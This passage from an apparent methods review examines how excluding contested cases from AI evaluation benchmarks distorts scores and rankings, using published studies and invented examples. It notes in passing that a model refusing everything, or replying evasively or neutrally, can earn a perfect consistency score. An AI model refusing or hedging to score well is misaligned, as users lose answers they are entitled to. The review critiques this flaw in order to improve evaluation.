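A system that refuses everything therefore gets 100. Gupta and colleagues report refusal rates alongside the score, which makes it possible to work out how each system did on the pairs where it answered both prompts:

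| System | Consistency | Refused one prompt | Refused both | Consistency without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.9 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 42.5 |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.5 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, but removing the refusals hardly changes these scores. Other kinds of evasion may matter more. In 15 percent of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 replied to both prompts that it lacked the information, and the judge could count two such replies as agreement. Neutral replies also count as consistent, so a system could score well by telling everyone that both sides have a point.

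Consistency isn't always what the user wants, either. A student preparing for a debate may need the best case for each side, and a system that provides both hasn't contradicted itself. The VAL-Bench prompts partly avoid this problem by asking what the system believes. A system can also hold a bad position consistently, so the score measures how stable a position is, not whether it is acceptable.

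### Discretion when principles conflict

Another approach compares how people and systems settle conflicts between principles. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which of two responses better followed each one. This sorts the pairs into three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other.
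- **Conflict:** some principles favor one response and some favor the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either response.

In two safety datasets, principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs. An evaluator could also flag cases by looking for these conflicts, which doesn't require several people to judge each pair. This method would miss disputes about matters the principles don't cover, such as length.

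For each pair of principles, the researchers counted how often an annotator sided with one over the other when the two conflicted. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to give each principle a priority weight. They ranked the principles for people and for each model, and measured the share of principle pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

| Compared with human annotators | HH-RLHF dataset | PKU-SafeRLHF dataset |
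|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B reward model, trained on the dataset | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

Two unrelated rankings would order about 50 percent of pairs differently, so DeepSeek-V3's priorities on HH-RLHF resembled the annotators' no more than a random order would.

This method lets a system differ from people on individual cases as long as it weighs the principles in a similar way. But it treats all the human annotators as one person. If half of them put safety first and half put helpfulness first, the combined weights might not describe any of them. Like any Bradley-Terry scores, the weights also can't show circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

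The results also depend on GPT-4o's reading of the principles. In HH-RLHF pairs where there was a consensus of principles, human annotators went against it 28.9 percent of the time, which Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary discretion. GPT-4o did so only 0.65 percent of the time, but its own judgments had determined that consensus. Some of the human "arbitrariness" may be disagreement with GPT-4o about what counts as cruel or helpful.

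### Who sets the threshold

The share of cases that count as contested depends heavily on how much disagreement one chooses to require. Zhang and colleagues' broad definition covers 24 to 39 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset, while a definition that requires strong preferences on both sides covers only 11 to 15 percent. When they applied their detector to WildBench, they inspected the top 5 percent, but nothing in the detector's scores indicates that disputes end there.

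A developer who sets the threshold after seeing the results could flag the cases its own system failed. The WildBench method calculates a prompt's divisiveness from the responses of five leading systems, so using different systems might change which prompts are flagged. To avoid both problems, evaluators can fix the threshold in advance and base the flags on human judgments of responses from systems they aren't testing.

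### Credit for hedging everywhere

If a conduct score covers only contested cases, a system can do well by hedging on every question. The test should therefore include clear cases too. An evaluator can subtract the share of clear cases on which the system hedges from the share of contested cases on which it does:

| Invented system | Hedges on contested cases | Hedges on clear cases | Difference |
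|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks a side | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always hedges | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Hedges selectively | 70% | 10% | 60 |

This works only if the flags are accurate. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 120 pairs, of which 28 were contested, and missed the other 92 contested pairs. A system that hedged on exactly the contested pairs would hedge on 23 percent of the flagged pairs and 10 percent of the rest, so it would score 13 instead of 100. Detectors of this quality can help an evaluator choose which cases to send to more annotators, but they aren't accurate enough to supply the flags for a conduct score.

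The difference also doesn't measure how useful the hedging was. "It depends on your values" and a clear account of what someone would give up with each choice both count as hedging, but only the second helps them decide. Judging usefulness requires a standard for good advice and annotators who can apply it.

### Reviewing flagged cases

Zhang and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers examine divisive prompts and either remove them or evaluate them separately. Removal is easier, so designers may never re-examine the cases they flag. Dickerson and colleagues recommend logging a system's abstentions and making them open to review. Buyl and colleagues also call for human review of how annotators and models use their discretion.

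For each flagged test case, an evaluator could name a reviewer, set a review date and record the outcome. If the reviewer finds that some annotators overlooked an error, the corrected case can count toward the agreement score again. If the prompt was unclear, someone can rewrite it and collect new judgments. If people still disagree, the case stays in the conduct test.

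## Whether the excluded cases are the hardest ones

A metric that leaves out disputed cases may be leaving out the hardest ones, but a case can be hard in three ways. It can be contested, meaning people disagree about what the system should do; error-prone, meaning systems do badly on it; or high-stakes, meaning a wrong answer does serious damage.

A case can be hard in one way and easy in the others. People disagree about how long a condolence note should be, but little depends on the answer. But everyone agrees that a system shouldn't tell a nurse to give ten times the normal dose of morphine, and that mistake could kill someone. Showing that excluding contested cases hides the hardest ones therefore requires evidence that contested cases also tend to be error-prone or high-stakes.

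Agreement filters tend to remove contested cases, though not very accurately when few people judge each one. Suppose 80 percent of a dataset's cases split people 90–10 and the other 20 percent split them 60–40. A filter that requires three randomly chosen annotators to agree drops 27 percent of the first group and 72 percent of the second. Because the first group is much larger, 60 percent of the dropped cases are ones on which nine people in ten agree.

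An evaluator can't tell from the filter's rule how error-prone the dropped cases are. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives an example from outside alignment, a benchmark that asks models to predict missing links in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The benchmark leaves out 71,094 of 112,199 relevant meanings. These tend to be the rarer ones, but they weren't consistently harder. When Li added them as possible answers, one model was better at ranking the correct answer above the excluded meanings than above the included ones, while another was worse.

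### Do systems do worse where people disagree?

The most direct evidence comes from moral dilemmas. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma, of whether the person's behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable.

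The researchers asked ten language models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had. For each dilemma, they calculated the gap between the share of "acceptable" answers from the model and the share from people. The gap averaged about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A panel that drew its answers from several models had a slightly smaller average gap of 0.22.

The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed and grew as disagreement increased. When people were almost evenly split, it reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high.

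However, the measure itself produces part of this pattern, as two simple systems show. One always gives the majority's answer, and the other tosses a fair coin every time.

| Share of people in the majority | Gap if the system always gives the majority answer | Gap if the system tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
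| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at the five levels of consensus, so both systems would average about 0.25, the same as the GPT models. The first would seem to fail on contested dilemmas and the second on clear ones, although neither treats the two kinds differently. How the gap changes with disagreement depends largely on how decisive a system is.

The GPT models' gap of 0.34 on the most divided dilemmas is smaller than the 0.45 a system would get by always giving the majority answer. If 0.34 is their average for the most divided fifth of the dataset, they must have averaged about 0.23 on the rest, which is slightly worse than the 0.20 that the majority answer would have produced there.

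The remaining evidence suggests that the models were too decisive. If people split 55–45, a gap of 0.34 means the model gives the same answer in roughly 80 to 90 percent of its runs. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on one judgment in these cases, usually "acceptable".

The models also sometimes took the minority's side. The researchers repeated the test at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, and GPT-4o-mini's average gap rose from 0.25 to 0.34. A system that always gave the majority answer would have an average gap of 0.25, so GPT-4o-mini must have given the minority answer on some dilemmas. If it did so equally often at every level of consensus, it gave the minority answer on about 18 percent of them.

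People and models also gave different reasons, and this finding doesn't depend on the gap. The ten values that models mentioned most often, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people's top ten. Models drew on a narrower range of values at every level of consensus, and the difference grew on ambiguous dilemmas. Repeated answers from one model are bound to resemble each other more than comments from dozens of strangers do, but that alone wouldn't explain why the difference grew.

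Russo and colleagues then tried to close the gap by adding values to the prompt that people mention when discussing similar topics. They report that the gap on the most divided dilemmas fell from 31 percentage points to 5. This is surprisingly low, because even 32 answers drawn at random using the exact human share would miss an even split by about 7 points on average. Getting that average down to 5 would take about 64 answers per dilemma.

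The models in this study are several generations old, and the gap measures only how well a system reproduces the spread of opinion. The study therefore shows that these models represented disagreement poorly, but not that they gave worse advice on contested dilemmas.

Researchers can also start from a system's errors and ask whether people disagree about them. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a dataset of borderline prompts that a strong guard model (a model that screens prompts for harm) had misclassified. On the 225 prompts with two or more annotators, people agreed only moderately about which were harmful (kappa = 0.55). This fits the idea that models make more errors on contested cases, but without a comparison set of prompts that the guard model classified correctly, we can't tell whether agreement on the errors was unusually low. Some of the "errors" may also be disputed cases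 where the guard model's label matched one side's view and the answer key matched the other's.

### A filter that lowers the measured harm rate

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a benchmark of harm to disabled people, provides a more useful test because its designers had disputed cases reviewed again instead of dropping them. They had three AI systems answer 175 prompts, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Two of four annotators labelled each of the 525 responses as harmful or safe. The two disagreed on 143 responses, and a fifth rater settled those.

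| System | Harmful, agreed responses only | Harmful, all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.8% | 32.0% |
| Grok-3 | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Phi-4 | 10.1% | 16.0% |
| All three | 17.5% | 23.6% |

The fifth rater judged 57 (40 percent) of the disputed responses harmful, compared with 17.5 percent of the agreed ones. Dropping the disputed responses would therefore have lowered the measured harm rate by about a quarter, but it would not have changed the systems' ranking.

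Arithmetic partly explains this result. Each disputed response had one vote for "harmful" and one for "safe", so settling the disputes by coin toss would have marked half of them harmful and raised the overall rate to about 26 percent. When harm is uncommon among the agreed responses, almost any way of settling the disputes raises the rate. But an evaluator who reports only the agreed responses will understate how often people see harm.

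The corrected figure depends on one rater, who had tested AI systems for harm but had no lived experience of disability. Kim and colleagues note that this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators with the relevant disability did. A rater with that disability might have raised the figure further.

Dropping the disputed responses would also have distorted a comparison between groups of users, by making the systems look safer for neurodivergent users while barely changing the figure for blind users. For prompts about neurodiversity and learning disabilities, the harm rate was 12.8 percent on agreed responses and 17.5 percent on all responses. For prompts about vision, it was 38.2 percent on agreed responses and 37.3 percent on all responses.

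### Comparing the data before and after filtering

Evaluators can check what a filter did without settling the disputes. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of how models assign responsibility and blame for harmful events. Two experts in social psychology answered 8,800 questions, choosing "no", "low", "medium" or "high" for each. The researchers removed the 1,161 questions (13 percent) on which the experts disagreed and compared the dataset before and after the removal.

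The overall composition hardly changed. Invented scenarios rose from 60.7 to 62.5 percent of the questions, and no feature of the scenarios that the researchers checked shifted by more than 2.4 percentage points. But small changes in composition can conceal large differences in how often a filter removes each kind of case:

| Kind of question | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenario | 5,344 | 4,776 | 11% |
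| Real-life story | 3,456 | 2,863 | 17% |
| The person acted intentionally | 6,097 | 5,405 | 11% |
| The person did not act intentionally | 2,703 | 2,234 | 17% |
| The person had a duty to prevent the harm | 3,087 | 2,740 | 11% |
| The person had no such duty | 2,993 | 2,413 | 19% |

The filter removed real-life stories at more than 1.5 times the rate of invented ones, and accidents more often than deliberate acts. These groups overlap, so the table can't show which feature made the experts disagree. The answers also became more clear-cut. For blame in the invented scenarios, "medium" fell from 27 to 24 percent of the labels, while "high" and "no" each rose by about two points.

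Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't recover the excluded disagreements. The checks also don't show whether models do worse on the removed questions. An evaluator could find out by scoring each model against the two experts separately. If a model matches each expert on the disputed questions about as often as is possible given that the experts disagree, those questions aren't especially error-prone.

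Filtering may matter less for rankings than for absolute scores. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), nine people rated 253 AI-written subject lines for online mental health support. Requiring at least six of the nine to agree left 137 subject lines and removed some ratings more often than others, but the models' ranking did not change. The ranking also stayed the same in the disability benchmark.

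However, one of the 15 comparisons between models reversed when Li restored the excluded word meanings. That reversal disappeared under a different accuracy measure and when Li adjusted for how rare the excluded meanings were. Filtered data may therefore be good enough for choosing between two systems, but a developer who has to show that harm stays below a fixed limit could get the wrong answer from it.

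The opposite mistake is to study only contested cases and assume that the findings apply to every case. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi (2026) tested a pattern from an earlier study of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, also by Choi, people disagreed more when the second sentence contained certain logical expressions, such as negations. But most of the study's data came from sentence pairs on which exactly three of five annotators had originally agreed.

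Choi measured the difference with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random item from one group has higher agreement than a random item from the other, minus the chance that it has lower agreement. In the selected data, delta was −0.284, meaning that sentences with these expressions had less agreement. Choi then looked at about 30,000 sentence pairs that nobody had selected for disagreement. All seven comparisons gave slightly positive values. The largest was 0.059, below the 0.10 that Choi had set in advance as the smallest effect worth attention.

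One study measured agreement with 100 labels per item and the other with five, so only the direction and rough size of the effects are comparable. But a coarser measure would normally shrink an effect without reversing its sign. An evaluator who wants to know what makes cases contested should therefore sample from all the intended cases, since a pattern among the disputed ones may come from how they were selected.

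### Do mistakes on contested cases cost more?

Mental health is a natural place to look for a link between disagreement and stakes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented user messages. They used eight five-point scales for qualities such as potential harm and empathy, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to apply them. The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance between each rating and the mean of the three ratings.

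Disagreement was greatest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), and lowest for responses about ADHD (0.461). The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Disagreement didn't rise steadily with the severity of the user's condition, since it was 0.512 for low severity, 0.497 for moderate and 0.552 for high.

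Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards. One first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold response might stop the user from seeking help. The third emphasised cultural context and gave high marks for setting boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI. Few did, so this psychiatrist gave 92 percent of responses a 2 for boundaries. A filter that dropped such cases would discard considered professional judgments on some of the most dangerous conversations a system can have.

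Members of the public seem to agree most about the least and most harmful prompts. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Their ratings varied most for prompts of middle-to-high harm, such as a question about which objects academic papers mention most often in connection with self-harm. They varied less for prompts that were clearly harmless or clearly dangerous.

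Part of this pattern comes from the scale. If the average rating is 95, the standard deviation can't exceed about 22, whereas with an average of 50 it can reach 50. The researchers also chose mostly borderline prompts, so the results at the extremes come from only a few examples. Still, the result suggests that an agreement filter would keep requests for obviously dangerous help and drop many requests whose danger depends on who is asking and why.

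In data on cyberbullying, people agree more about the severe cases. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators had rated as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe.

| Most common label | Comments | At least four of five annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5,137 | 22% |
| Moderate | 3,929 | 28% |
| Severe | 487 | 45% |

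A filter that required four matching labels would raise the share of severe comments from 5 to 9 percent. It would remove more than half of the severe comments, but an even larger share of the others.

This is a weak test of stakes, however, because the severity label and the measure of agreement come from the same five people. If three annotators call a comment moderate and two call it severe, it counts as a disputed moderate comment, but it may be a real threat that three people missed. Bisharat and colleagues also left out the 15.5 percent of cyberbullying comments that had no single most common label. "Severe" is also at the end of the scale, where annotators can differ in only one direction. The psychiatric study avoids the first problem because the researchers set the severity of each message in advance, but it has only three raters.

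The kinds of disagreement also depend on the system being tested. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compares eight model releases, annotators usually differed by one step, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". An earlier study with a similar rating scale, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), found that more than half of the disagreements about Claude 3.5 Sonnet were over whether to record a response as a refusal or as not at all harmful. For Pixtral 12B, a notable share of the disagreement concerned severe harm. Dropping disputed responses might therefore lose little information about a cautious system but much more about a dangerous one.

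Stereotypes about which disputes are "moral" aren't a reliable guide to how much is at stake either. In the image-safety study *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators whose comments mentioned care for others or purity gave clearly higher harm ratings, but agreement on those images was only slightly lower.

### Many disputes are trivial

Zhang and colleagues found that many disagreements about AI responses concern length or format, which is the best reason to think that exclusion does little damage. If two responses contain the same correct advice and annotators disagree about bullet points, a metric loses almost nothing by dropping the pair.

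But even if most disputes are trivial, a filter can still remove many of the high-stakes cases. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cases, of which 50 are high-stakes. People disagree on 250 cases, and 25 of those are high-stakes:

| | High-stakes | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed, so dropped | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| Kept | 25 | 725 | 750 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Nine in ten disputes are trivial, yet the filter removes half of the high-stakes cases. An evaluator can't infer how many high-stakes cases are disputed from what disputes are usually about. Someone has to rate the stakes of every case to find out, preferably before anyone collects the judgments.

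A filter that removes cases with low agreement could also keep the most serious ones. In the disability benchmark, annotators agreed relatively well about responses that could cause physical harm and poorly about responses that expressed pity or ignored a disability. Such a filter would keep most of the physically dangerous responses. Whether it would drop the most serious cases depends on how much weight one gives to being pitied or ignored, and people with different disabilities disagreed about that.

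Some cases are clearly hard in all three ways. In the kidney-allocation study by Dickerson and colleagues, people were divided, most models were much more decisive than people, and a patient's life would be at stake in a real decision. No study described here measures all three on a broad sample of ordinary requests. The evidence therefore supports checking for overlap in each domain, but it is not enough to tell whether the excluded cases are the hardest in general.

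### Filters and group identity

Dropping disputed cases can also remove the views of a particular group. Jafari and colleagues cite the finding that annotators' demographic characteristics predicted much of their disagreement in DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings for conversations with AI systems. DIVE, from 2025, is a similar dataset for image generators.

However, group identity usually explains only a small part of the variation. In the study with 100 raters, features of the prompts explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings, while the raters' characteristics explained about 2 percent, or 7 percent if combinations are included. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation in their data was between prompts, which limits how much the raters' characteristics could explain.

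People within a group disagree a good deal too. In the experiment that trained models to be less toxic, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* reports agreement about toxicity of 0.33 to 0.44 within groups of men, women, liberals, conservatives, and Black and White participants, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The study also found large differences between groups on some questions. For example, Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than White participants of rating a response higher for emotional awareness.

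A weak average effect can still matter a great deal for particular cases. Suppose one person in five belongs to a group whose members all consider a certain response insulting, while everyone else considers it harmless. If five randomly chosen people judge the response, there is a 33 percent chance that none of them belongs to the group, and a unanimity filter then keeps the response and labels it harmless. Otherwise, the filter almost always drops it. The chance that all five belong to the group and label it insulting is about 1 in 3,000.

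Across many such responses, about 99.9 percent of the labels that pass the filter would therefore be "harmless". The filter removes nearly all evidence of the group's view, even though it doesn't refer to anyone's identity. An evaluator would find perfect agreement in the remaining data and might conclude that the question was never controversial.

### The same filter on training and test data

Developers often filter a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. The validation pairs for HelpSteer2-Preference, for instance, went through the same filter as the training pairs. As a result, the system has no disputed cases to learn from, and the developer cannot discover the problem from the test set because it has none either.

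In the example of the insulting response, nearly all the training labels mark such responses as harmless, so the system learns to produce them. Nearly all the test labels do too, so the system gets an almost perfect score even though it insults one user in five.

Some invented scores show why the test can't reveal what training left out. Suppose a developer trains one system on filtered pairs and another on the same number of pairs drawn at random from the unfiltered data:

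| Training data | Score on clear cases | Score on contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pairs | 90 | 50 |
| Random pairs | 90 | 65 |

A filtered test includes only the clear cases, so the two systems tie at 90. They would tie whether filtering the training data had improved or worsened performance on contested cases, so the test can't show which happened. The developer might still take the tie as evidence that filtering did no harm.

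Choi ran into an extreme version of this problem. Choi originally planned to check whether the two measures of agreement were correlated on the sentence pairs that both studies covered. But all of those pairs had been chosen because exactly three of five annotators agreed, so one measure was constant and the correlation couldn't be calculated. Likewise, a test set of only unanimous cases can't show how a system's performance changes with disagreement.

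No published experiment seems to filter the training data and the test data separately and compare all four combinations. The toxicity experiment comes closest on the training side. Training on full-consensus data reduced toxicity much less than keeping every rating did, though the smaller amount of data may explain much of that. Another language model scored the trained systems' responses, so the researchers could detect the difference without relying on test labels that had passed the same filter.

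A fuller experiment would train one system on filtered cases and another on the same number of randomly chosen cases, then test both on clear and contested cases separately. If the two did equally well on the contested cases, filtering would not have hurt performance on them. This could well happen, since a system may learn from clear cases how to be considerate or when to ask a question, and apply that to contested ones.

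Restoring the disputed cases to the test helps only if the scoring captures how models differ on them. Bisharat and colleagues found that two models with similar accuracy against the majority label could differ greatly in how well they matched the spread of annotators' judgments. A test that includes the disputed cases but gives each one a majority label could therefore miss the same differences as a test that excludes them. Scoring against the individual judgments, or scoring how the system handles the dispute, would show these differences.

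A developer who has good reasons to filter the training data can still set aside a random test sample before filtering. The sample can be small. If it has 500 cases and 100 of them are contested, a score on the contested cases would have a standard error of at most about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large failure.

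## Calculating and reporting what the exclusions could change

An evaluator who hasn't scored the excluded cases can still calculate how much they could change a comparison between two systems. The evaluator needs only the excluded share, W, and the systems' scores on the remaining cases.

### The exclusion identity

A score averaged over all the intended cases is a weighted average of the score on the kept cases and the score on the excluded ones. The same holds for the difference between two systems' scores:

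$$D_{\text{all}} = (1 - W)\,D_{\text{kept}} + W\,D_{\text{excluded}}$$

Li, who restored the excluded word meanings in the WordNet benchmark, uses this identity to work out when a ranking could reverse.

Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 cases are contested. An evaluator drops them, so W is 0.3, and tests two systems on the other 700. System P scores 90 percent and system Q scores 86 percent. If nothing is known about the contested cases, either system could get anywhere from none to all of them right.

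| System | Score on agreed cases | Lowest overall score | Highest overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Q | 86% | 60.2% | 90.2% |

The two ranges overlap almost entirely. P could be 32.8 points ahead overall or 27.2 points behind.

The break-even point is more informative than the bounds. Setting $D_{\text{all}}$ to zero gives

$$D_{\text{excluded}} = -\frac{1 - W}{W}\,D_{\text{kept}} = -\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times 4 \approx -9.3$$

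Q therefore ties with P overall if it leads by 9.3 points on the contested cases. P got 28 more of the agreed cases right, so Q has to get 28 more of the contested ones right. Li states the threshold as the change in the lead between the two parts, which here is 4/0.3, or 13.3 points, from P leading by 4 on the agreed cases to Q leading by 9.3 on the contested ones.

The same four-point lead is much safer when the filter removes fewer cases:

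| Excluded share | Lead Q needs on the excluded cases |
|---|---|
| 5% | 76 points |
| 10% | 36 points |
| 20% | 16 points |
| 30% | 9.3 points |
| 50% | 4 points |

P would be certain to keep its lead across all 1,000 cases only if the filter had removed no more than 38 of them. If a filter removes more than half the cases, no lead is certain to hold. For example, if it removed 510 cases, P could get all 490 remaining cases right and Q none, yet Q would still lead overall if it was right and P was wrong on every excluded case.

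These calculations treat the scores as exact. On 700 cases, a four-point lead has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the two systems' errors are unrelated, and usually less if they tend to fail on the same cases. A 95 percent interval for the lead runs from about 0.6 to 7.4 points, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 1.4 to 17 points.

### Narrowing the range

Li suggests labelling a sample of the excluded cases to see whether the break-even point can be ruled out. Suppose the evaluator scores both systems on 100 randomly chosen contested cases and P leads by 7 points. The standard error is at most about 7 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from Q leading by 7 to P leading by 21. Under the scoring method used for the sample, this rules out the 9.3-point lead Q needs to break even.

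Recorded votes can also narrow the range without further testing, if the evaluator scores a system's choice by the share of annotators who agree with it. If annotators split 60–40 on every contested case, a system must score between 40 and 60 percent on those cases. P's overall score then lies between 75 and 81 percent and Q's between 72.2 and 78.2. Q could still win, since it could lead by up to 20 points on the contested cases. If the majority averaged less than about 54.7 percent, Q's largest possible lead on those cases would be under 9.3 points and P would stay ahead overall. But five annotators who all pick a side can't split more evenly than three to two, so an evaluator would need larger panels to find a majority that small.

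The identity also requires the filter to remove whole cases, but some filters remove individual responses within a case. Suppose a reward model earns credit on a prompt only if it scores the right response above every wrong one, and a filter removes some of the wrong responses from each prompt. Li proves that comparing models separately on the kept and removed responses may then give no information about how they rank overall. In an example based on Li's proof, with four prompts, model A scores the right response above all the kept wrong responses on only two prompts, and above all the removed ones on only the other two. Model B succeeds against both sets on one prompt and against neither on the other three. A does better than B on each set separately, but B earns credit on one prompt and A earns none.

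| Wrong responses included | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept only | 50% | 25% |
| Removed only | 50% | 25% |
| All | 0% | 25% |

Model A leads by 25 points on each part and trails by 25 points when the test includes everything.

### Two ways to score the contested cases

Suppose the evaluator now scores all 300 contested cases, first against the majority label and then on how well each system handles the dispute. P usually picks a side, while Q more often sets out the options or asks the user what matters to them.

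| Scoring of the contested cases | P, contested | Q, contested | P, overall | Q, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 62% | 55% | 81.6% | 76.7% |
| Handling of the dispute | 30% | 60% | 72% | 78.2% |

P wins under the first method and Q under the second, although both methods score the same responses. With majority labels, P leads on both parts, so it would lead overall however the evaluator weighted them, but the winner depends on the weights when handling scores are used.

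Adding the two parts to get 78.2 percent is a value choice, because it counts handling a dispute well as much as matching people on a case where they agree. If the evaluator values each handling point at $v$ agreement points, P's overall lead is $2.8 - 9v$, so Q leads only when $v$ is above about 0.31. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding clear mistakes might reasonably choose a lower value, and the data could not show that choice to be wrong.

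The total also gives contested cases a weight of 30 percent, which may be the right share for the benchmark but not for the requests users send. With the same scores on each part and a $v$ of 1, P would win if fewer than about 12 percent of requests were contested. An evaluator can make these choices visible by publishing the two scores separately and stating the weights used in any total.

### Exclusions in existing benchmarks

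Li's November 2026 study audited ten widely reused benchmarks in areas such as product recommendation, document search and predicting links in databases. The original data were available for seven of them. Those seven left out between 20 and 99.97 percent of the units they could have covered, and six left out more than half.

These figures measure scope and don't show that a benchmark is bad. The 99.97 percent figure is for Amazon-Book, where each unit is a pairing of one user with one item. Keeping a tenth of the users and a tenth of the items would already remove 99 percent of the pairings.

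The documentation is a clearer problem, because it doesn't fully describe the restrictions in five of the ten releases. One citation benchmark, for example, tests a 2019 paper only if at least six of its references are also in the dataset, a condition Li had to reconstruct from the files.

Li could measure the effect of exclusions on rankings in the WordNet benchmark, where one of 15 comparisons reversed. In that comparison, the model DistMult led the model ConvE by 0.0057 on the kept candidates, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. On average, 63 percent of the candidates for each question were excluded, so the break-even change was 0.0090. The actual change was 0.0253, and ConvE led by 0.0104 on all the candidates. The reversal depends on the accuracy measure, and Li did not adjust the intervals used to identify it for making 15 comparisons.

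Three filtered coding benchmarks give more reassuring results. Li compared how systems ranked on each one with how they ranked on the larger benchmark it came from, then did the same for random subsets of the same size.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Pairs of systems in opposite order | Range for random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 of 2,294 | 4 of 276 | 1–9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 1,699 | 2 of 276 | 0–6 |
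| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 of 1,140 | 935 of 11,628 | 615–975 |

The filters removed 71 to 87 percent of the tasks but changed the order about as much as a random cut would have. None of the changes was statistically clear enough to count as a reversal.

The general-knowledge test MMLU is an exception. MMLU-Pro, a harder version, dropped questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, and a later review removed others. On the remaining MMLU questions, Li found 36 clear reversals among 11,781 pairs of systems. In every one, the system that fell behind descended from Llama-2 models, which made up four of the panel's eight members. Li can't separate the panel's effect from that of the later review, but a simulation on BigCodeBench shows how large a panel's effect can be. With random panels of eight, including a model on the panel lowered its score on the remaining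 tasks by about 4 points, because its failures helped decide which tasks were kept.

Evaluators who use AI judges to identify contested cases face a related risk. The direction of any bias is unclear because disagreement between judges is a different criterion from failure. Li recommends naming the models that voted and reporting their scores separately from those of other models.

Li studied coding tasks, not human preferences between AI responses. Tests can show whether a coding solution works, and the three coding filters did not select tasks by whether people agreed about the answer. An agreement filter removes the cases where a system that takes sides and one that asks questions are most likely to differ. The coding results are therefore weak evidence that an agreement filter would preserve the rankings.

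### What a report should disclose

Readers can do these calculations only if the evaluator publishes the inputs. For P and Q, an adequate disclosure could fit in a short table:

| Item | Invented entry | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded share | 300 of 1,000 intended cases | Calculate the bounds and the break-even point |
| Rule | Drop a case if any of five annotators prefers the other response | Repeat the filter or try a looser one |
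| Reasons | 180 disputes over style, 70 over morals or safety, 30 unclear prompts, 20 errors that some annotators missed | Judge how much the excluded cases matter |
| Scores by agreement level | P 90% and 62%; Q 86% and 55% | Check whether the ranking holds where people disagree |
| Individual annotations | Five judgments per case, with anonymous annotator codes | Apply a different treatment |
| Second treatment | Handling scores of 30% for P and 60% for Q | See whether the winner depends on the treatment |

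Published research often leaves out this kind of information. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. A language model extracted the details, after a check showed that it matched an agreed human answer key about as often as two people matched each other. For 90 percent of tasks, the papers stated how annotators were recruited, and for 86 percent, how many items were annotated. They mentioned training for only 19 percent and released usable guidelines for 34 percent. They also often omitted agreement figures and how disagreements were resolved, especially when the annotation was used to evaluate a model. The search terms favored papers that emphasize human annotation, so reporting rates across the field may be lower.

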